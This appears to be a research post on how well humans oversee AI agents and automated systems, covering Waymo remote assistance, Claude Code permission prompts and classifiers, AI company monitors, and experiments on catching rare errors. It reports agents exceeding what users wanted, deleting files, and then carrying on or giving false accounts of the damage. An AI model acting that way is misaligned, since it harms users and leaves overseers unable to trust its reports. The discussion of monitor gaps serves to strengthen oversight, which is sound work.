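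Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. They support this with research on older automation, short studies of people using AI and developers' accounts of their own work. This evidence makes the decline plausible, but it doesn't show how fast people who oversee agents lose their skill. It also applies less to someone who hears from an agent once a fortnight and otherwise does demanding work of her own.

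Bainbridge asked how a person could know which of a computer's decisions to reject if the company had installed it because it makes better decisions than people. She thought an operator could judge at most whether a decision seemed acceptable in general terms. An overseer who knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a colleague is still saving files to the old server, is in a better position. But neither practice in inspecting disks nor a test of technical skill would give the overseer that knowledge.

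### Rules that require practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. (At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.) Some regulators now require such practice.

According to Gan and Gan's summary of US nuclear regulations, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

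The shift requirement comes to at least 56 hours a quarter. The manager receives six or seven queries in that time, and if she spends twenty minutes on each, she gets a little over two hours of practice. The reviewer with 50 queries a day would easily meet a requirement based on hours, but hours alone would not ensure that she had seen a dangerous request. Reactor operators address that gap by practicing abnormal events every year, and the test checks whether the practice has worked.

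To fly passengers on a type of aircraft, US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, which Gan and Gan also cite, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well the pilots flew a precision approach by hand.

But a practice requirement only maintains the skills it makes pilots practise. All of Casner's pilots were working for airlines, yet none still practised navigating by beacon, and making three takeoffs and landings would not have changed that. The limits on how long pilots may go without flying at all better match the evidence on forgetting. Casner and colleagues report that pilots without passengers may go almost two years without flying if they navigate by sight, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which demands more thinking.

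Encouraging practice without measuring it is an even weaker safeguard. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and could not easily find out how often they practised.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific than any of these rules. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight, and the organisations that use them to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It has no equivalent of the reactor operator's quarterly shifts or annual test, so each organisation has to decide how often its overseers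 need to practise and how to check that they can still do the job.

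## Records from driverless cars and AI agents in use

Shortly before eight on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but the Waymo car had been the first to stop for it.

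This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The board had not determined a cause when it released the report in March.

Nothing in this case shows that rarity caused the wrong answer. The NTSB has not said how long the assistant looked, what the picture showed or how often this question had come up before. The low-prevalence effect could have made the assistant reluctant to say "yes" if Waymo's cars mostly send the question about buses that are merely parked, because "no" would then nearly always be right. But if the cars mostly send it after stopping for flashing lights, "yes" is the usual answer, and a poor picture or a slip of the finger is a likelier explanation. The wording may also have contributed,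 since it combines two questions.

The car's software may also have been at fault in other cases. Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing its buses since the school year began. A month before this incident, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB describes a person giving a wrong answer in only one of the cases.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles. His staff analysed the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and asked whether a slow connection had given the Austin assistant an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to the company's US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

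All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, but his staff doubt this after the Austin case. The assurance is more plausible when an assistant suggests a path, since the car can detect a cyclist in it and wait, than when an assistant reports whether a bus's signals are active. In the second case, the car's software presumably could not determine the answer itself, so it has little basis for overruling the assistant.

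### How many cars one person serves

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that the frequency "varies". Waymo called the figure a trade secret in its letter to Markey, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

Waymo disclosed more about its staffing. About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for just over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time, so each hour of an assistant's work covers about 34 rides. An assistant would answer about 27 queries in eight hours if cars needed help once in every ten rides, or about three if they needed it once in every hundred. Those rates are only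 illustrative, and the true number of queries could be higher or lower.

According to Waymo, the average time between a request and its answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant spends looking at the scene. She then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. She has not been watching the scene before the request and has no time to study it, so she faces the out-of-the-loop problem with every query. Unlike Christiano's overseer, she can't take hours over a decision, because a car stopped in traffic needs an answer soon.

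Waymo trains its remote assistants with recordings of real events, certifies them for each type of request and requires them to recertify every six months. It measures their accuracy and speed, and team leaders coach them monthly using a sample of their answers. Sampling finds common errors more easily than rare ones. If a supervisor checks 2% of all answers and a dangerous kind of query comes up 50 times a year, she would see about one of those queries a year. Aurora, Tesla and Zoox also described ways of checking their staff's work, but none of the four companies gave an error rate. Waymo also declined to describe any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance had played a part.

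On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many of the city's traffic lights dark. In the affected area, 829 Waymo cars were driving at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed down, some cars sat at intersections, and within an hour the company suspended its service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day, though ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of them.

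Each car may rarely ask for help, but the same problem can confuse hundreds of cars at once, and a staff large enough for the average day will then be too small. Waymo now marks areas that have lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The filing covers only how long the answers took, so we don't know whether hurried assistants also made more mistakes.

### Prompts that people almost always approve

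Coding agents have produced much better data. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

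Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. But a perfect overseer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of them should have been refused. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to refuse, but it isn't a fair comparison, because a plan contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and a user can send it back before the agent has done any work.

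An approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests people let through, so Anthropic ran a study that included some. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the commands to its "auto mode" classifier, an AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead.

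The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

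The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that people and models will catch each other's mistakes. They often could have in Shi and colleagues' comparison, but the people there were answering questions, not clicking through prompts while trying to finish another task.

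Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop resembles the shift to a stricter criterion in the vigilance experiments. But Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands (the false-alarm rate), so we can't calculate their criterion or their sensitivity (d′). Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

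Even if the number of prompts caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen relatively few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. On these figures, asking people less often might raise the share they refuse from 5% to only 17%.

Real users might do better than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose. Some testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered much. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

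Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the test in the announcement that auto mode would replace most permission prompts. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The same announcement compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted commands because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages don't show how often sessions were flagged.

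Testing on clearly dangerous commands may also make the classifier look better than it is. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they have an advantage over any classifier if they read the prompt. Anthropic conceded that auto mode could be worse for people who check every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

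### When the prompts become rare

All of these figures come from settings where prompts are frequent and danger is rare. The overseer is in much the same position as the reviewer with 50 queries a day, though Anthropic puts the number at dozens or even hundreds.

That arrangement is disappearing. On 14 August 2026 auto mode started becoming the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

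Other products are changing in the same way. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automated review mode interrupt the user at all. Someone who starts five chats a day would have about one interrupted chat every three days.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have before.

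Results from frequent prompts may not apply to the few that remain once a classifier approves routine actions. A larger share of these prompts should involve harmful actions, and a user who learns that the classifier has just blocked three actions in a row has good reason to be suspicious. But she may have stopped following the work long before. She may also still expect requests to be harmless, just as people in the vigilance experiments who had practised with rare signals still expected few of them.

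In the planted-command test, testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had referred all 937 to people, and rarity made no difference to their answers, they would have overruled it 85% of the time. A person who sees one such request a week, with a warning attached, should do much better, but Anthropic has not published a test of how much better.

An agent can also stop because it needs help, regardless of what the permission system requires. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why the agent stopped in 500,000 turns of Claude Code, where a turn is the work between one stop and the next. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. The research on rare targets therefore doesn't cover most of what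 an agent asks, since a choice between two reasonable designs has no target that the user could miss.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can recognize, to some degree, when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That may be true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow,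 stuck or doing too much (17%). The data don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked for permission only before irreversible actions would make about four requests in a task of 500 actions, few enough for a person to read with care.

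### What users say they do, and what they catch

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

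Three quarters of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's C drive, questions every deletion and prefers to carry out the justified ones personally. If people do behave this way, they focus their attention where it matters most, and their average approval rate makes them look more careless than they are. But these habits are self-reported, and only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a command that should have drawn this kind of attention.

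*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of damage by AI agents. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. One person switched off a tool's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be repaired.

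In the reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account. An overseer who relied on the agents' own summaries would not have learned of the damage in most of these cases. Users noticed the damage at once in 83% of the reports where this was known, but people can't report damage they never discover, so the real share is probably lower. The collection also leaves out every harmful action that a user stopped in time, so it can't show how often people's answers are right.

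Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured both what people catch and how sure they are. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom had noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said an invented reference "snapped me out of it". The researchers then had 36 people with basic or better Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed an automatic check that reported the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a defect that the check missed, so participants had to find it themselves. They had been told that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

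Participants fixed these silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the evidence on skill, since people can know how to use an agent without knowing how to check its work.

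Rarity can't explain why people missed these defects, because four of the six tasks contained one. People can overlook an agent's mistakes even when mistakes are common, if the work looks finished and has passed an automatic check. An AI system that asks less often will not solve this problem unless people use the extra time to look more closely.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, someone who gets one query a fortnight will have lost that alertness by the time the next bad request arrives.

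### The people behind the monitors

Staff at AI companies oversee their companies' own AI agents but see very little of what the agents do. Thousands of these agents write code and run experiments, while other AI models monitor them and flag suspicious behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies had published about this by November 2026. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, including Anthropic's auto mode, for their developers.

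Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. AI models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50, which is roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. Christiano's imagined system would consult a person at least ten times as often, on one decision in 100,000. Problems should be more common in the cases Anthropic's reviewers see than in Christiano's random selection, but the reviewers depend on AI models to choose and summarise those cases.

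A small group of reviewers can also have the problem Waymo had in San Francisco. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, reading them all would take almost two years, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

Noticing a flag quickly does not ensure that the run is stopped promptly. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

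The companies have tested their monitors more thoroughly than the people who review what the monitors escalate. Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions to measure how often Anthropic's classifier missed them. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

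Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They warn that reviewers who suspect a test may do better than usual, so a good score could overstate how many flaws are normally caught. To judge the reviewers separately, a company would also have to count how many planted flaws reached them, because they can't catch flaws that the monitors never passed on.

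## Experiments on keeping people accurate when the cases that matter are rare

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work to measure how well reviewers perform, but planted cases may also make reviewers better. Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory have failed, and planting cases is one of the few methods that have reduced it.

Several of those failures come from experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, two years after they first reported the effect. Chen and Howe (2016) summarise the results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Making people search for longer did not reduce misses when the search was difficult. Having two people search the same images did not help either, because when one missed a target the other tended to miss it too. Adding a second, frequent target helped only if it was the same kind of thing as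 the rare one. A common tool made people better at finding a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Bursts of frequent targets helped people catch rare ones. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten times during the search, they also saw a block of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Their miss rate was then no higher for the rare targets than for the frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made them more willing to report a target (a lower criterion).

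Feedback usually makes the low-prevalence effect worse, but in this experiment it reduced the effect. Caruso and colleagues explain that people received feedback only during the bursts, so they judged from the bursts how common targets were.

Researchers later tried bursts on laboratory staff who screen cells for cervical cancer and on airport baggage screeners. The bursts lowered their criterion too, and this time d′ also rose. However, Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a burst fades over a few dozen cases. A reviewer with 50 queries a day might therefore need a new burst every day. A manager with 26 queries a year would take more than a year to see that many cases, but nobody has tested whether the benefit would last across the two-week gaps between queries.

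### More time to look

The failure of longer searches matters because the main argument for asking people rarely is that they can take longer over each answer. In most of these experiments, people could already search for as long as they liked. They stopped because they had decided there was nothing to find, and making them wait doesn't change that decision.

Researchers have also tried to make people use their search time better. Some tracked participants' eyes and showed them the parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this neither made participants search more thoroughly nor reduced the low-prevalence effect. Showing each display in two halves also failed. Filming participants improved their detection overall, but rarity reduced it as much as it had without the camera.

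People search for longer when they expect to find something. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, participants took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide that an image held no target when targets were rare. When planted targets made them common, the average was 22.8 seconds, though nobody had told participants to slow down.

More time may still help. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that perhaps only more time and attention can reduce such errors. A delay gives people more time, but it doesn't make them pay more attention.

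An overseer may also gain more from extra time than these participants did. Someone who looks at a picture for ten more seconds sees the same picture, whereas a manager with twenty minutes can open some of the copied files or ask her colleagues whether anyone still uses the old server. This new evidence could raise her d′, but she has to think it is worth looking for, and after 25 harmless requests she may not. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, but that doesn't mean the others would have found it if the software had made them wait.

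A short delay can still prevent slips of the finger, which account for some misses in easy searches. For example, an agent could disable its "approve" button for ten seconds before an irreversible step. This would be easy to add, but it would barely change the overseer's sensitivity or her criterion.

### Known targets among the real cases

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker and three colleagues, January 2026) tested whether planted targets work as well when scattered among the real cases as when they come in a burst.

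In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each student searched one set of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. Each also searched a second set with 50 extra displays. For about half the students, the extra displays came together in the middle of the set, and half of these displays contained a T. For the other students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered at random through the set. After each extra display, students saw whether it had contained a T and, if so, where.

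The researchers counted only the answers to the 250 ordinary displays. In the set with extra displays, participants found more of the Ts, and the two ways of arranging the extras worked about equally well. Participants also took about a quarter of a second longer in that set to decide that a display held no T.

In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more participants improved at finding it. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os.

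This seriously limits the usefulness of planted queries. A company that plants only requests to delete files may make its reviewers better at catching dangerous deletions but no better at noticing that an agent is about to email a client list to the wrong person. The researchers suggest that planting a variety of weapons might prepare people for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. The 2007 result with tools gives some reason for hope, because the frequent tool and the rare one were different objects.

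The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people while they searched displays of 24 letters. Four-fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, such as Ts, and the rest were of the other kind. Participants found 75.6% of the real targets with planted targets, up from 68.0% without them. They inspected about as many letters before giving up on an empty display (16.8 on average, against 16.5), but they looked first at letters that resembled the commonly planted target. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the improvement. They were about as likely as before to look straight at a target and fail to recognise it.

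In the fourth experiment, 81 people did a similar task, and about half of them received feedback on the planted targets. Detection of real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and the improvement did not depend reliably on feedback. The researchers therefore think that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people who received none missed about 30% of the planted targets, and planted targets can't change people's expectations if they go unnoticed.

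Gains of six to eight percentage points are useful but modest. In the third experiment, planting targets reduced misses by only about a quarter. Real targets also appeared in 10% of cases, compared with 1% in the overseer examples, so the experiments don't show how well planted cases work when real ones are very rare.

The researchers suggest that the planted targets improved sensitivity, since detection rose and false alarms did not. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. In the fourth experiment, a lower criterion alone could have produced the same rise in detection while raising a false-alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.5%, which would be easy to miss. The eye-tracking results are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed. They also suggest that planted queries would help most when an overseer has a long log to search. If she reads only a two-sentence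 request, she has nowhere else to look, so any benefit would have to come from a change in her criterion.

### Planted weapons at airports

Many airports already plant test cases in screeners' everyday work. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine immediately displays a message that the threat was fictional. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

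Some evidence from airports suggests that the system improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and in which screeners said it made the work more engaging. Airports that adopt the system may also differ in other ways, such as how they train their staff. Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly because, according to the paper, performance data from the system are classified.

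Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the planted threats. This high rate doesn't show that planting threats helped, because there was no comparison with screeners who worked without them. If planted threats are easier to spot than real weapons, the rate also doesn't show how many real weapons the screeners would find. A screener could also raise her hit rate just by stopping more bags.

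The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's planted images. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked flawed or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the machine had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. If screeners learn to recognise fakes, they may start to look for fakes instead of weapons, and their scores will overstate how well they detect real weapons.

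A planted query could have the same fault. The manager would probably be suspicious if an agent that was copying client files asked to erase the payroll system. A better test would be a request to erase the old server when one folder had failed to copy, since a real problem would look like that. Obvious cases can still be informative, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. As in that test, a planted action must never run, even if the overseer approves it.

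### A second reader

Chen and Howe compared planted cases with the usual safeguard in breast screening, a second reading. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether it would be better to have only one radiologist read each mammogram and use the time saved to read planted cases.

Chen and Howe tested the use of planted targets on volunteers, with seven pairs of first readers. In one experiment, people looked for a faint T in a noisy image. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. They told participants about the planted targets and why they were there, because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. In both arrangements, other volunteers checked at least some of the suspected targets.

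Chen and Howe estimated odds of about 9 to 1 that planted cases led to more hits than double reading, and about 6 to 1 that they led to more false alarms. The odds were about 11 to 1 that planted cases lowered the criterion, but only about 3 to 1 that they raised d′. In a second experiment, with blurred disks that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and d′ was about the same in the two arrangements. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

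This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the experiment compared planted cases with a second reader rather than with no intervention, and they did about as well for what Chen and Howe treat as the same workload. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. It suggests that planted cases can work without deception, since participants knew about them and still changed their criterion. An organisation could tell its overseers that some queries are tests without saying which.

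Evidence on whether a second reader helps is contradictory. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe a 2021 experiment by Kunar and others in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers in a laboratory mammogram task than people working alone. Psychologists also disagree about what Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007. Chen and Howe report that pairs did not solve the problem, as does *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, but Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list the same paper as evidence that pairs helped.

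How much a second reader can add depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two reviewers stops 70% of bad actions and 0.5% of good ones, and that an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss a bad action 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and they stop about 1% of good actions. Treated as one overseer, the pair has:

d′ = 1.34 − (−2.33) = 3.67, and c = 0.49

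Each reviewer alone has a d′ of 3.10 and a c of 1.03, so the pair is both more discerning and more willing to refuse than either reviewer alone. The second reviewer adds nothing if the two always make the same errors.

*Errors in visual search* offers a possible reason for the conflicting results. If people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, a second reader should catch many of them. But the experiments also found that people consistently miss some hard-to-see targets, and a second reader may well miss them too.

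Two overseers who read the same misleading summary from an agent are likely to make the same mistake. A second reviewer would probably add more if she saw different evidence, such as the files themselves, or looked for a different problem. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind than when one person looked for every kind. A company could have one reviewer check whether an agent's request would lose data and another check whether it would leak private information. It would have to pay both reviewers, and a small firm may not have a second person to ask.

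### Asking for the most suspicious item

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that eliminated the effect. The researchers asked people which item in the display looked most like the target, rather than whether a target was present. When a target was present, people often chose it, no matter how rare targets were.

The method makes people choose an item every time, so they don't need a criterion for how suspicious an item must be before they report it. The drawback is that they also choose an item when there is no target, and an airport could not search an item from every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had chosen was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in that second answer.

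An overseer nearly always has to take the second step, because the agent needs a yes or a no. The first step could still help when there is a lot to examine. An agent could ask the manager to pick the riskiest of its next twenty actions before she approves them, which would at least make her compare them. But she might decide that even the most suspicious one was fine, as Gillies and Kosovicheva's participants often did.

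A reviewer with a fixed amount of time could use the first answer differently. She could choose the five most doubtful of her 50 daily queries and investigate those thoroughly, whether or not she thinks any of them is bad. This would replace her criterion with a quota for investigation, and she would decide about the five only after gathering more evidence. Nobody has tested this with AI queries.

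### Rewards

Rewards should change the criterion, and signal detection theory predicts by how much. Suppose that a share p of queries is bad. An overseer who wants to do as little harm as possible should refuse a request when

L > (1 − p)/p × (harm of a false alarm)/(harm of a miss)

where L is how many times likelier her evidence would be if the action were bad than if it were good. When half of the queries are bad and the two errors are equally harmful, L only has to exceed 1. When 1% are bad, it has to exceed 99. A reward scheme could cancel the effect of that rarity by making a miss cost her 99 times as much as a false alarm.

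Navalpakkam and colleagues found that people take both rarity and reward into account, and that larger rewards can restore the detection of rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues, who report this, also cite two studies with contradictory results. In their own experiments, each with 36 participants, people looked for three possible targets under a time limit and earned points that counted as entries in a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

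An organisation can't easily reward overseers for their answers to real queries, because it often won't know which answers were right. It would need planted queries, as in the scheme that Yin, Su and Li analysed. Some of these should be harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise an overseer could earn every reward by refusing everything.

### Pledges and false feedback

Other attempts rely on motivation instead of money. Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments in which untrained participants, 20 per group, looked for a target that appeared in 4% of images. The table compares each treated group with a group that received neutral information or none.

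| What participants received | Task | Misses | False alarms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false report that they were missing about 40% of cancers | Mammograms | Fewer | More | Lower criterion |
| False reports of high rates of both misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | More | Lower criterion |
| A pledge to do their best, with a statement of why the task mattered | Letters | Fewer | No reliable change | Higher d′ |
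| The same pledge and statement | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change | Neither |
| A passage on how accurate readings may save lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No reliable change | Lower criterion |

In the first experiment, the reports also stated that most people missed 20%. Another group read that they were missing only about 16.5%, and they performed no differently from people who received no report. Bad news did change people's answers. Those who received it also took longer to decide that an image showed no cancer, although they rated their own effort lower than the other groups did.

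The results for pledges are harder to interpret. Kunar and colleagues suggest that a pledge adds nothing because people who look for cancer are already motivated. By that reasoning, the passage about saving lives should have added nothing either. Each comparison involved only 40 people, the evidence that the passage changed participants' criterion was weak, and Mackworth's appeals to his watchers had made no difference.

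A company could easily tell its overseers why a miss matters, and it has little reason not to. It could include the consequences in each high-stakes query, so that the manager reads "nobody can restore these files" as she decides. The experiments lasted only a single session, so it is unknown whether such a reminder would still have any effect by the twentieth query.

False feedback is more troubling because it would require a company to lie to the people it relies on for honest judgement, and they might stop believing its true reports if they found out. The lie could also do harm if they believed it. Participants became more willing to report cancer but no better at recognising it, so an overseer who received false feedback would probably refuse more good requests as well as more bad ones. She would also misjudge how much anyone should trust her approvals.

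Planted queries offer an honest alternative to false reports, because the organisation can tell overseers their real miss rate. That rate might be alarming enough, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, more than twice the miss rate given in Kunar's false reports. Nobody has published a test of how overseers respond to accurate miss rates. They might become more careful, or they might refuse too much for a few weeks and then go back to their old habits.

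### Giving the task back for a while

All these methods keep the person in the role of judge. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) instead had people do the task themselves for a short time. Their participants monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks by hand. Over the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the automation's failures. Some of them then managed the engine display manually for ten minutes before the automation took over again.

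Participants who were given a manual period detected significantly more failures afterwards than people whose engine display had stayed automated throughout. The manual period helped whether everyone in a group received it or only those who had been monitoring poorly. An organisation might therefore save effort by giving work back only to overseers who do badly on planted queries.

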